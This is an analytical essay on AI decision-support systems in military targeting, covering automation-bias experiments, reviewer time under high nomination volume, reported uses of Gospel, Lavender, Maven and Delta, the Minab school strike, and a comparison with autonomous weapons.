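An explanation should help people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, but many explanations only make people accept more recommendations. In *Black Box Warfare*, adding explanations reduced the soldiers' aversion and led to what the researchers call more thoughtful evaluations. That is an improvement if the soldiers approved more sound strikes without approving more unsound ones, and a danger otherwise. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made users think critically about an output and verify it independently.

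This fits the engine scenario, in which students chose sensibly once they had the computer's reading and the gauges side by side. In the warehouse case, an explanation such as "frequent visits after dark" only restates why the score is high. Showing the analyst the hours when no drone was overhead would help more, because the flour deliveries could have happened then.

Training has a similarly mixed record. In Skitka's experiment with pairs and single operators, some students were told only that they could verify the aid's instructions. On average, they obeyed 3.8 of the six wrong ones. Students who were told that they must verify the instructions obeyed 3.3, which was not significantly fewer. Those who were taught about automation bias and its two kinds of error obeyed 2.6, about a third fewer than the first group but still 43 percent of the instructions that the gauges contradicted. Showing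 the word "verify" beside each instruction had no effect. These results could give armies a reason to teach the bias explicitly and expect little from warning labels. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a short introduction to AI could turn a sceptic into an overconfident beginner, though a survey of different people at one time cannot prove this.

No form of training in that experiment reduced errors of omission, a result Skitka and colleagues also report in the published version. Explanations can't help with these errors either, because when the system flags nothing, there is no output to explain. The obvious remedy is to have someone search a sample of the unflagged material by hand. That uses up some of the time the software saved, so a busy headquarters is likely to drop it first.

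Manual searches would also keep people in practice. Evidence on loss of skill comes mostly from outside the armed forces. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI in colonoscopies (bowel examinations). In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22 percent a few months afterward. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the drop. For a military staff, the risk is greatest when the link to the software fails, because the people who then have to build a target folder from raw reports may never have done so. An army can test for loss of skill fairly cheaply by switching the system off during an exercise and comparing the results with those of a staff that still works by hand.

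## Speed and volume when software proposes the targets

A headquarters needs time to search by hand through material the software did not flag, and it has less time for each case when the software proposes more targets. Faster nomination can therefore weaken human control even if the software is wrong no more often than the staff it replaced.

### The time left for each case

If three reviewers each spend ten hours a day on nominations, they have 1,800 minutes between them. With 100 nominations a day and one reviewer per case, each case gets 18 minutes, enough to open the original reports and perhaps call someone who knows the area. With 1,000 nominations, each case gets 1.8 minutes, about enough to read a summary. Keeping 18 minutes per case at that volume would take 30 reviewers. If all three reviewers must read every case, each has six minutes per case at 100 nominations a day and 36 seconds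 at 1,000.

Now suppose, using invented percentages, that 5 percent of nominations are wrong at either volume, and that a reviewer catches 80 percent of the mistakes in 18 minutes but only 20 percent in under two. Of 100 nominations, five are wrong and one of those gets through. Of 1,000, 50 are wrong and 40 get through. Mistaken approvals have risen fortyfold, by a factor of ten because there are more nominations and a factor of four because reviewers have less time to check each one. A test of the software would not reveal the problem, because 95 percent of its nominations are correct in both cases.

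A long list of approved targets also creates pressure to use it. When coalitions ran out of prepared targets over Libya and elsewhere, the shortage limited their bombing, though nobody had planned it that way. Once software supplies targets faster than aircraft can strike them, aircraft become the scarce resource, and a commander with a full list has to justify leaving aircraft on the ground. The staff then decide which target to strike next without asking whether the strike is worth making. This can happen even if every reviewer has plenty of time.

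A force can also lower its threshold for what counts as a target. Suppose a program ranks people by how likely they are to be fighters, and 95 percent of the top 100 are fighters, as are 80 percent of the next 400 and half of the 500 after that. A staff that nominates only the top 100 wrongly nominates five people. If its commander wants 1,000 names, it goes further down the ranking and wrongly nominates 335. A force can also widen the category of targets, for instance by targeting ordinary members of an armed group where it used to target commanders. It usually knows less about the people it adds.

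Hiring more reviewers would restore the time available for each case, but it would not stop the threshold from falling. Keeping the threshold fixed would still leave pressure to strike every target above it.

Evidence on how software that proposes targets is used in real wars comes from official statements, named witnesses, anonymous sources and inference. An official statement commits a government to a claim that others may later check, though governments tend to praise their own programmes. Anonymous officers may know more, but readers cannot tell how much of their account is first-hand.

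### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military has used a system called Gospel to propose buildings and other structures as targets in Gaza. The best evidence of its speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli armed forces until January 2023. He told the news site Ynet later that year that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that during the 2021 war a new machine produced 100 a day, half of which the military attacked. Journalists have identified this machine as Gospel, which is a reasonable inference. In early November 2023, the military said its targets division had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza since the war began the month before. That would be over 400 a day, although some were probably on file already.

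Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported their account in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The Israeli military disputes the account.

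| Subject | Anonymous officers | Official Israeli reply | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" | How many people the military attacked because of a mark |
| Review | One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently | How long reviews took on average |
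| Errors | About 10 percent, from a check of several hundred cases | The military does not use AI to identify terrorists | What counted as an error and how staff drew the sample |
| Civilian harm | Early in the war, officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant | Staff assess the expected harm of each strike individually | How often strikes came near that limit |

Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or a week for the three reviewers in the earlier example. At 18 minutes each, it would take them just over a year. Checking the target's sex is quick because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, but it catches only one sort of mistake and would miss, for example, a male teacher who shares a name with a fighter.

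If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 people, but nobody has shown that it did. Staff presumably judged the sample against other intelligence, which can also be wrong. The rate also excludes later mistakes. Officers told Abraham that phones sometimes passed to a relative, and that the military sometimes bombed a house after the intended target had left.

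The officers described all the effects of volume discussed above. One recalled superiors shouting "Bring us more targets", and said that on days when too few people had high enough ratings, the military attacked people with lower ones. Another said that the total kept changing because it depended on how strictly the staff defined a Hamas operative. By the officers' account, the military had approved the use of Lavender's lists after the sample check and did not require staff to examine why the software had chosen someone. That policy is enough to explain the short reviews, though automation bias may also have contributed.

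Some other evidence supports the officers' account. In February 2023, the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a talk at Tel Aviv University about a machine-learning tool that starts from known members of an armed group and finds others who resemble them. He presented it as an aid to intelligence officers. His description is hard to reconcile with a denial that the military uses AI to identify terrorists, unless the denial means only that a person makes the final identification. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike on an ordinary fighter. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after that day's attack but said they remained lawful.

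None of this confirms the 20 seconds or the 10 percent. The military has published neither its review logs nor the sample check, and outsiders cannot match a particular strike to its rating. The figures come from six officers describing their own part in killings, which gives the figures some credibility, but the six may not represent every unit or every month of the war.

### The campaign against Iran

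The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. The US called its part Operation Epic Fury. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). That is an average of about 460 a day. An Israeli official told the paper that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets.

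In May, Stanley (2026) told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks. This official figure counts strikes and does not show how quickly anyone reviewed them beforehand. Planners had prepared many of the targets before the war, and the number of reviewers is not public.

Stanley also credits the software with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he writes that the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours. Both can be true if they refer to different steps, but he does not say where either measurement starts or stops. A lawyer cannot review a target folder in seconds, so the first figure must either cover something like a data search or leave out legal review. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces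 in the region, supported the data-search reading in March when he said on the record that AI tools sift data in seconds and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

Stanley adds that advanced AI often sifts data more accurately than any analyst alone, but gives no figures. However, in Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have surely improved since then, but the Pentagon has not released newer numbers.

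The evidence on what Maven did in Iran is weaker. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior US officials said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped to choose weapons. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied coordinates. Two anonymous people familiar with Maven's use told the newspaper that combining it with Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations.

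It is unclear from these accounts what Claude did. Summarising reports, ranking targets and proposing new ones would be very different roles. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. Anthropic mentioned the use of its tools in the attack in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, but its lawyers cited media reports, so the filing does not independently confirm those reports. Any findings about Claude may also have little relevance to later operations, because the Pentagon was about to move its classified AI work to other models by September, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

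### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The building had once belonged to an adjacent Revolutionary Guard naval base. The Washington Post analyzed satellite images and found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that a play area was visible by 2017.

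No official inquiry has publicly found that AI, old data or human error caused the strike. The US military opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment that the United States was at fault. Officials who described that assessment anonymously to reporters pointed to old data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that officers had created the strike coordinates from outdated information supplied by an intelligence agency. KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, ran a similar account from a US official and a person briefed on the findings. Several outlets may have spoken to the same few people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

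Other anonymous sources emphasize human decisions more. Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* says that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings were built into the platform that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note that identified the site as a school.

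Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also relies on anonymous sources. The headline's choice between blaming humans and blaming AI does not fit decision support, because old data, a hurried commander and a fast program can all contribute to the same strike. A person can always be blamed, since a person always makes the final decision. An outdated record would explain why the school was classed as military, and the bypassed warning would explain why nobody corrected the record. Neither would show whether Maven proposed the site, moved it up the list or only displayed it.

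The site may have become a target without any AI. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the United States had prepared targets in Iran for decades, and that he would be surprised if this one had not already been on a list. If it was, faster nomination did not put the school on the list, but volume could still have affected vetting. Three people who know the vetting process said that, given the speed and scale of the operation, older targets may not have been checked again. Another said that the amount of data passing through the target database could have overwhelmed the analysts. Both accounts are inferences by informed people and do not establish what happened.

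A fresh check would not have been difficult in this case. Semafor notes that public information showed a school on the site, and that satellite images showed the new walls and the separate entrance. A reviewer who had only the old file would have had little reason to doubt it. Two minutes probably would not have been enough to compare two pictures taken ten years apart, though eighteen might have been. The staff should have been able to tell from the warning in the database which files needed a longer check.

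There were also fewer people to review targets. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the teams that help the US military check targets for risks to civilians had been cut by 90 percent. A cut that size reduces the time available per target to a tenth, as does a tenfold rise in nominations. Together, they reduce it to a hundredth. No published figures show how close the Iran campaign came to this.

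The investigation has moved slowly. A general from outside the regional command submitted a report in April, and the command kept it. A US official told CNN the delay reflected a need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers. CNN's other sources complained that the command had locked down interviews that might have helped officers still planning strikes. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. The official said the investigation replaced that stage.

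The Associated Press (2026) noted that after more than 120 days the administration had neither accepted blame nor released findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would not publish its report until after the November elections. It had still not done so by early December.

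A UN fact-finding mission has concluded that the United States committed war crimes in Iran. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. Even a more convincing finding that strikes were unlawful would not establish what part the software played.

### Delta in Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta system began as a shared map. It combines drone video, satellite images and reports from soldiers and sensors, so that a unit can see what its neighbours have found and pass a target to whoever can reach it. Ukraine's defence ministry has added AI that marks enemy vehicles in the video. The ministry says the software can spot up to 70 percent of the enemy equipment in view and finds about 12,000 items a week, or roughly 1,700 a day, though the count may include the same tank several times. These figures come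 from a government that also promotes the system abroad.

Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker quoted by Air Force Times, says that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He was talking about drones, not Delta.

Delta differs from Lavender in ways that matter for review. Its AI looks for tanks and guns, which are easier to recognise than membership of an armed group. Many of these targets are near a front line that most civilians have left. They also move, so a correct report loses its value within minutes. A misidentification may waste a drone or a few shells, but people could die if the vehicle is an ambulance or belongs to the Ukrainian side. The ministry's figures measure how much the system finds. They do not show how often such errors happen or how much of what it finds soldiers check before they fire.

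### What speed buys

Armed forces have good reasons to want speed. A missile launcher can leave its shelter, fire and drive off, and a force that finds it ten minutes too late cannot protect the people it fired on. Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026 that AI gives an advantage in "targeting cycles", among other things. The Washington Post's two anonymous sources said that Maven and Claude had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. They may well be right, but no public data show how many Iranian launches the faster targeting prevented.

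Doing one step faster can also leave more time for another. Suppose a launcher stays in the open for 40 minutes. If staff take 25 minutes to find it in the video and a missile takes ten to arrive, they have five minutes to check for civilians. If software finds the launcher in five minutes, they have 25 minutes to check. Software can also help tired analysts, who are likely to be less careful. Stanley recalls analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video.

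Software could do some of the checking. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps would flag anomalies for a person to examine. That might have worked in Minab, but the database reportedly held a warning already, and commanders went ahead. A second warning would have helped only if someone had been obliged to act on it.

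Whether faster software leads to more checking depends on how a force uses the hours it saves. Suppose preparing a target folder used to take six hours and now takes one, and the staff have 600 hours a day. They can still produce 100 folders and spend five extra hours checking each, or they can produce 600 folders and check each no more than before. Defenders of speed usually have the first use in mind, but figures like 13,000 targets in a few weeks suggest that the second is at least tempting. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control if AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

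Jack Shanahan, the general from Project Maven, told the Washington Post that as the tempo of a war and the pressure for targets rise, there must be checks that the nominated targets are legitimate. He also said that supplying a model with current and accurate data had been the biggest challenge since Maven's early days.

The argument from protection is much stronger for moving targets than for fixed ones. The school and the naval base next to it were fixed sites. Hitting many such sites in the first hours, before the enemy can disperse or fire back, is a real military advantage. But the United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so they could have finished checking the old files beforehand or left out any they had not checked.

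### The records that would decide

The closest thing to a test of the two views comes from Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's vision models in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, found no evidence that the models reduced civilian harm there and reported in its headline that harm increased. This does not show that AI caused the increase, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year and the number of strikes that used Maven is classified.

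Shabibi also recounts a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody had the time or the information to learn who was in it.

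Armed forces could settle much of the dispute with their own records. The two views predict different things as nominations increase.

| Measure | If speed frees time for checking | If volume weakens control |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per nomination | Steady or longer | Shorter |
| Share of planted false folders that reviewers reject | Steady or higher | Lower |
| Age of the newest intelligence at approval | Lower | Higher |
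| Warnings overridden per 100 approvals | Steady or fewer | More |
| Civilian deaths per strike on comparable targets | Steady or fewer | More |

Headquarters need to plant target folders they know to be wrong, because the approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are checking the software's nominations. If reviewers approve 98 percent of them, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A headquarters could do this safely only if someone removed the planted folders before they reached a pilot.

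Civilian deaths are the most important measure and the hardest to compare. Strikes on isolated radars kill fewer people than strikes on city apartments, whatever software proposed them, so a campaign-wide average mixes the effect of the software with the choice of targets. Investigators would have to match similar strikes planned with and without AI and examine a random sample on the ground. They would also need data on the force's own losses, since a faster process could justify some extra risk if it saved many soldiers or city dwellers from missiles. Most of the other records probably exist already, because a platform that handles a target from detection to strike can store the time of every click.

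## How the risks differ from those of autonomous weapons

In almost every attack described so far, someone could have refused. An autonomous weapon gives no one that chance between finding a target and striking it, which is a large part of why people fear these weapons more than decision support systems. Blanchard and Bruun find that the two technologies share many weaknesses, such as opaque models, poor data and failure in unfamiliar conditions, but that these weaknesses lead to harm in different ways.

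### The same mistake in a weapon and on a screen

Suppose a vision model mistakes a flour lorry for a type that carries rockets. If the model guides an autonomous weapon, the weapon strikes the lorry within seconds unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun call this a direct path from error to harm. If the model is part of a decision support system, it marks the lorry as a rocket carrier on an analyst's map. The path is then indirect, because the mistake harms nobody unless someone believes the label and acts on it.

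Armed forces want autonomous weapons because they can work where a radio link is slow or jammed. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U drone can find and attack targets without any contact with an operator. Armed forces want decision support because they have more data than people can read. Decision support is used in several phases of the targeting cycle, including mission execution, the only phase in which autonomous weapons act. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a person they have already chosen as a target reaches a particular place.

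Users of the two kinds of system also make different decisions and lack different information. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon makes a general decision, such as to destroy lorries of one type within ten square kilometres until four in the morning, and the weapon applies it to particular lorries. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) identifies the core problem as the user not knowing the specific target, time or place. A commander who approves a target proposed by decision-support software knows which building the aircraft will hit and when, but may not know why the software proposed it.

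Autonomous weapons and decision support call for different precautions. People can limit a weapon's targets, area and running time before launch, keep civilians away, or arrange to supervise it and switch it off. With decision support, the most important safeguard is users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard an output. Blanchard and Bruun add that a system may distort the user's picture of the situation even when it works as designed, because filtering information means leaving some of it out.

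An autonomous weapon usually doesn't spread its mistakes to other systems, and its fuel, ammunition and search area limit how many wrong targets it can hit. The exception is a software fault shared by thousands of weapons, all of which will misidentify the same kind of lorry. If a decision-support system wrongly labels a lorry as a rocket carrier, the error can spread through shared records. It may raise the score of the warehouse where the lorry parks, then of the driver, then of the people the driver telephones. If a strike follows, the entry "rocket carrier destroyed" may become evidence that more rockets are nearby. Shared records also make the error easier to fix, because one analyst can correct the label for every user, provided the software then recalculates the scores based on it.

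Mistakes are hard to trace with both kinds of system. A weapon's behaviour reflects choices by designers, testers, planners and operators, which Blanchard and Bruun call the "many hands" problem, and its model may be too opaque to explain. But investigators of a weapon's mistake can start from a definite event, a target profile and a launch order. With decision support, the decisive influence may come much earlier in the process. In the Minab case, for example, it is still unknown what part Maven played in the choice of the school. Investigators can use a good log to see what was on an analyst's screen, but they can't tell from it what the analyst would have noticed if the screen had been different.

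### Counting wrongful attacks

An indirect path is safer only if the people along it stop enough mistakes, and how many is enough depends on the number of cases. A simple model with invented figures illustrates this:

*W* = *N* × *e* × *m*

*N* is the number of cases, *e* the share that are wrong, and *m* the share of wrong cases that lead to an attack. *W* is the expected number of wrongful attacks.

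Nobody stops an unsupervised autonomous weapon, so all of its wrong attacks go ahead. If such weapons make 100 attacks and 5 percent are wrong, there are 5 wrong attacks. Decision-support software that nominates 1,000 targets with the same error rate produces 50 wrong nominations. If human reviewers pass a fifth of these, there are 10 wrong attacks, twice as many as the weapons make. To match the weapons' 5, reviewers could pass only a tenth of the wrong nominations. If the software then doubled its output to 2,000 nominations, they could pass only a twentieth.

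The experiments on automation bias suggest roughly how hard a tenth is to achieve. Students in Skitka's flight simulator followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions. At that rate, reviewers would let through about 33 of the 50. West Point cadets, in the easier rounds of the aircraft experiment, followed about 8 percent of the wrong AI advice, a rate that would let through four. But the cadets had only one picture to judge and gave their own answer before seeing the advice, so a busy targeting staff would probably do worse. The three reviewers in the earlier example, with less than two minutes per case, would let through 40.

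The process with the most wrongful attacks may still be the best, because it also hits far more real targets. Suppose that reviewers pass every correct nomination, and that another staff works without AI. This staff nominates 100 targets, ten of them wrongly, and its reviewers also pass a fifth of the wrong nominations.

| Process | Wrongful attacks | Attacks on valid targets | Wrongful attacks per 950 valid targets |
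|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without AI | 2 | 90 | 21 |
| Autonomous weapons | 5 | 95 | 50 |
| Software with reviewers | 10 | 950 | 10 |

The software leads to the most wrongful attacks in total but the fewest per valid target. If a force has to destroy 950 rocket launchers with or without the software, the software is better than both alternatives. If the force would otherwise have attacked 90 valid targets, and attacks 950 only because the software supplies them, the software adds eight wrongful attacks. Someone then has to argue that attacking the other 860 targets justified those eight. A claim that software reduces mistakes is therefore incomplete without the number of attacks the force would have made otherwise.

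The model assumes that each approved nomination leads to one attack. If the force has aircraft for only 400 of the 960 approved targets, and wrong targets are as likely to be attacked as valid ones, about four of the attacks will be wrongful, slightly fewer than with the autonomous weapons. The model also counts all wrongful attacks as equally harmful, although a bomb on a house will usually kill more people than a small drone that hits a lorry. It leaves out attacks on valid targets that kill more civilians than the staff expected.

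Assuming that both technologies have the same error rate is another simplification. A target nomination can be right on Monday and wrong by the time the aircraft arrive on Wednesday, whereas an autonomous weapon responds to what its sensors detect at the moment of attack. But the delay also gives staff two days to notice a mistake in the nomination, which is longer than anyone has to catch one made by the weapon.

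An average can also hide clusters of mistakes. Suppose all 50 wrong nominations come from one false rule, such as treating prepaid phone cards as a sign of membership in an armed group. Reviewers will then reject all 50 or pass all 50, depending on whether they recognise the problem. If they have an 80 percent chance of recognising it, the expected number of wrongful attacks is still ten, but four campaigns in five have none and one in five has 50. An army that tried the software in one campaign with no wrongful attacks could easily conclude that its reviewers were excellent.

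A more basic objection is that *e* and *m* are not fixed properties of a machine and its reviewers. The Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025) summarises a chapter in which the legal researchers Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Woodcock argue that comparisons between human and AI performance neglect how people and machines interact and how AI changes targeting itself. In the model, for example, raising *N* leaves less time for each case, which tends to raise *m*. To get realistic values, an army would have to measure *e* and *m* together, with its own staff using the software at the pace of a real operation.

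### Cases on the boundary

The same equipment can serve as an autonomous weapon or as decision-support software, although the model treats the two as separate. Blanchard and Bruun argue that the difference often depends on how a force configures and commands a system rather than on the machine itself. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses an intermediate category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. These definitions may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires the department to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

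Whether software is classed as decision support is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Software whose operator approves every nomination within seconds still counts as decision support, because no attack happens without that approval. The US directive does not cover such software if it is not part of a weapon system. Blanchard and Bruun warn that it can become a de facto autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. They see this risk in Israel's Gospel, whose reported workflow puts few obstacles between a recommendation and an attack. In the model, such passive approval brings *m* close to 1, and 1,000 nominations then lead to nearly 50 wrongful attacks, ten times the figure for the autonomous weapons.

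A quick approval can still be a real check if the person would reject a wrongly nominated target. A gunner who sees a missile on a clear radar picture may need only two seconds to decide. A commander can also order slower reviews without rebuilding the software.

If software sends a recommendation to a munition that searches for its own target, and nobody approves the recommendation, the combination is an autonomous weapon, even if a company sells the software as decision support. If an officer approves the recommendation, the category depends on what the officer chose. Under the US directive, a munition limited to a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous because that formation is a specific target group, whereas a model of tank is too general to count as one.

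Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not make clear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The officer chose the formation as the target, but the drones would have to work out which tanks had been in it.

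Classifying the software and the munition separately can also hide the risk of using them together. Suppose the recommendation is wrong 5 percent of the time and the munition, independently, picks the wrong object 5 percent of the time. At least one fails in 9.75 percent of cases (1 − 0.95 × 0.95), and an officer who checks only the recommendation cannot catch the munition's mistakes. Blanchard and Bruun report that some experimental programmes already connect decision support to fire control, so that AI automatically cues a weapon for its user. According to Just Security, autonomy may in future lie less in individual weapons than in networks of connected platforms. Definitions written for individual weapons would fit such networks badly.

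Whether an air-defence battery with a consent switch is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how much each use of the switch permits. In the Pentagon's terms, the battery is semi-autonomous if the crew must consent to each launch at a target they have selected, but autonomous if they consent once at the start of a shift, because the switch then only activates the weapon. The Patriot has a manual mode and an "auto-fire" mode, so it can change category within minutes. Klonowska draws the line elsewhere, in a panel discussion reported in Woodcock's *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (2023). She separates systems that can connect data processing to the use of force, whatever role people have in them, from those that need a person to turn a decision into action. By that test, the Patriot's software seems to belong with the weapons in both modes.

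Classifying an air-defence battery as decision support or as an autonomous weapon is of little help in judging how dangerous it is. The crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had the authority to hold fire, while an automatic battery far from any air route may endanger only incoming missiles. The Pentagon's approval rules partly reflect this. Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval before development and again before fielding, but human-supervised systems are exempt if they defend bases or crewed vessels against urgent or massed attacks and target only equipment, not people.

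A supervised weapon with an override still counts as autonomous, and that classification reflects part of the risk. If the operator is distracted or loses the radio link, a supervised weapon can still attack, whereas a target nominated by decision-support software goes unapproved and is not attacked. The override's benefit depends on the operator. If operators stop half of the wrongful attacks in the model, *W* falls from 5 to 2.5. People reviewing the software's nominations would have to catch 95 percent of the wrong ones to match that.

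Whether a supervised weapon counts as autonomous can also depend on policy. The American defence company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But its chief executive said in 2023, according to Just Security, that an operator must still decide whether to engage each target. An army could drop that requirement without changing the drone's capabilities, and outsiders might not know. According to a 2021 UN report on Libya, Turkish Kargu-2 drones may have attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

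A landmine is the simplest case. Once armed, it explodes when a person or vehicle sets it off, with no further human decision. It therefore fits a broad definition of an autonomous weapon, although it is debatable whether a pressure plate "selects" anything, and the US directive excludes mines. The definition describes the source of the danger, since whoever lays a mine does not know who will step on it or when. But it also groups a mine that can lie in a field for decades with a ship's gun that runs for minutes. A rule aimed only at AI would miss the mine, which contains none. For both weapons, how long they stay active and who may come near them are better guides to the danger than their sophistication.

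### Does a person in the process make it safer?

The case for decision support is that a mistake by the software kills no one unless a person accepts it. That person can telephone someone, check another source or wait, and no attack happens while they wait. At the same panel in The Hague, Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, argued that this protection is much weaker when software selects actions than when it detects objects in satellite images, because people who later use the detections can catch its mistakes.

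Pavlin's point favours using AI early in the targeting cycle, but early mistakes also have more time to become assumptions. More people see the label on the flour lorry than would see a last-minute recommendation, and each may see a version that looks more certain. The first analyst sees a doubtful label on a blurred image, but the commander may read "rocket transport confirmed" in a summary and have less reason to question it.

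The opposing argument is that decision support can do more harm because its influence is broad and hard to see. Reviewers cannot correct an omission they don't know about, such as a failure to mention that a family has moved into a correctly identified weapons depot. The model does not account for this danger, because *m* measures only how well reviewers handle mistakes they can see. Such omissions are the strongest support for Ekelhof's claim that unarmed software can matter as much as an autonomous weapon.

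The broad influence of decision support also makes it harder to test and govern. Engineers can test a weapon designed to recognise one type of radar against that radar and likely sources of confusion, but they have no comparable list of tests for a planning tool that answers any question. Diplomats have also given far more attention to autonomous weapons. In June 2025, Blanchard and Bruun found no multilateral forum dedicated to regulating decision support. Even the much older talks on autonomous weapons produced no mandate for a treaty at a UN conference in November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

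Users may also be less careful with decision support. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon knows that it will choose targets without further approval, and so has an obvious reason to limit where it flies. Someone who approves a system's target nominations can believe that human control is intact because a person signs off on every attack. At the panel, Neil Davison of the ICRC warned against reducing the human to a "rubber stamp" in decisions about killing. He asked whether users have the time and information to make the judgements the law requires.

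An army that uses both technologies cannot assume that decision support is safer than autonomous weapons just because a human makes the decision. It has to find out how many wrong target nominations its reviewers stop and how much its software leaves out.

### Nathan Wood's defence of autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons may also be less dangerous than this comparison has assumed. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), Nathan Wood, who studies military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that the duty to distinguish combatants from civilians binds the people who make attacks, not the weapons they use. He is answering critics who say that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell the two apart. Rifles and bombs cannot do so either, but soldiers use them lawfully by choosing suitable targets and circumstances, and Wood thinks they can do the same with autonomous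 weapons.

Wood adds that most autonomous weapons in use or development are meant for equipment such as tanks, ships and missiles, which sensors can often recognise reliably. Even a weapon aimed at soldiers does not need to infer their thoughts, because the law protects enemies who clearly express an intention to surrender, and software can learn to recognise raised hands or discarded rifles. Wood accepts that fighters without uniforms are harder to identify. A lookout with a mobile phone may be taking a direct part in hostilities but looks like any other person with a phone. In doubtful cases he would treat people as civilians, and he concedes that some weapons would be unlawful in some places.

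Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians are usually present. He assumes that the military advantage would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms well, but weapons less well, would kill the soldiers and mistakenly shoot three to five civilians, such as a cleaner whose mop resembles a rifle. Wood concludes that using the bomb would be unlawful if the drone were available, because attackers must minimise civilian harm.

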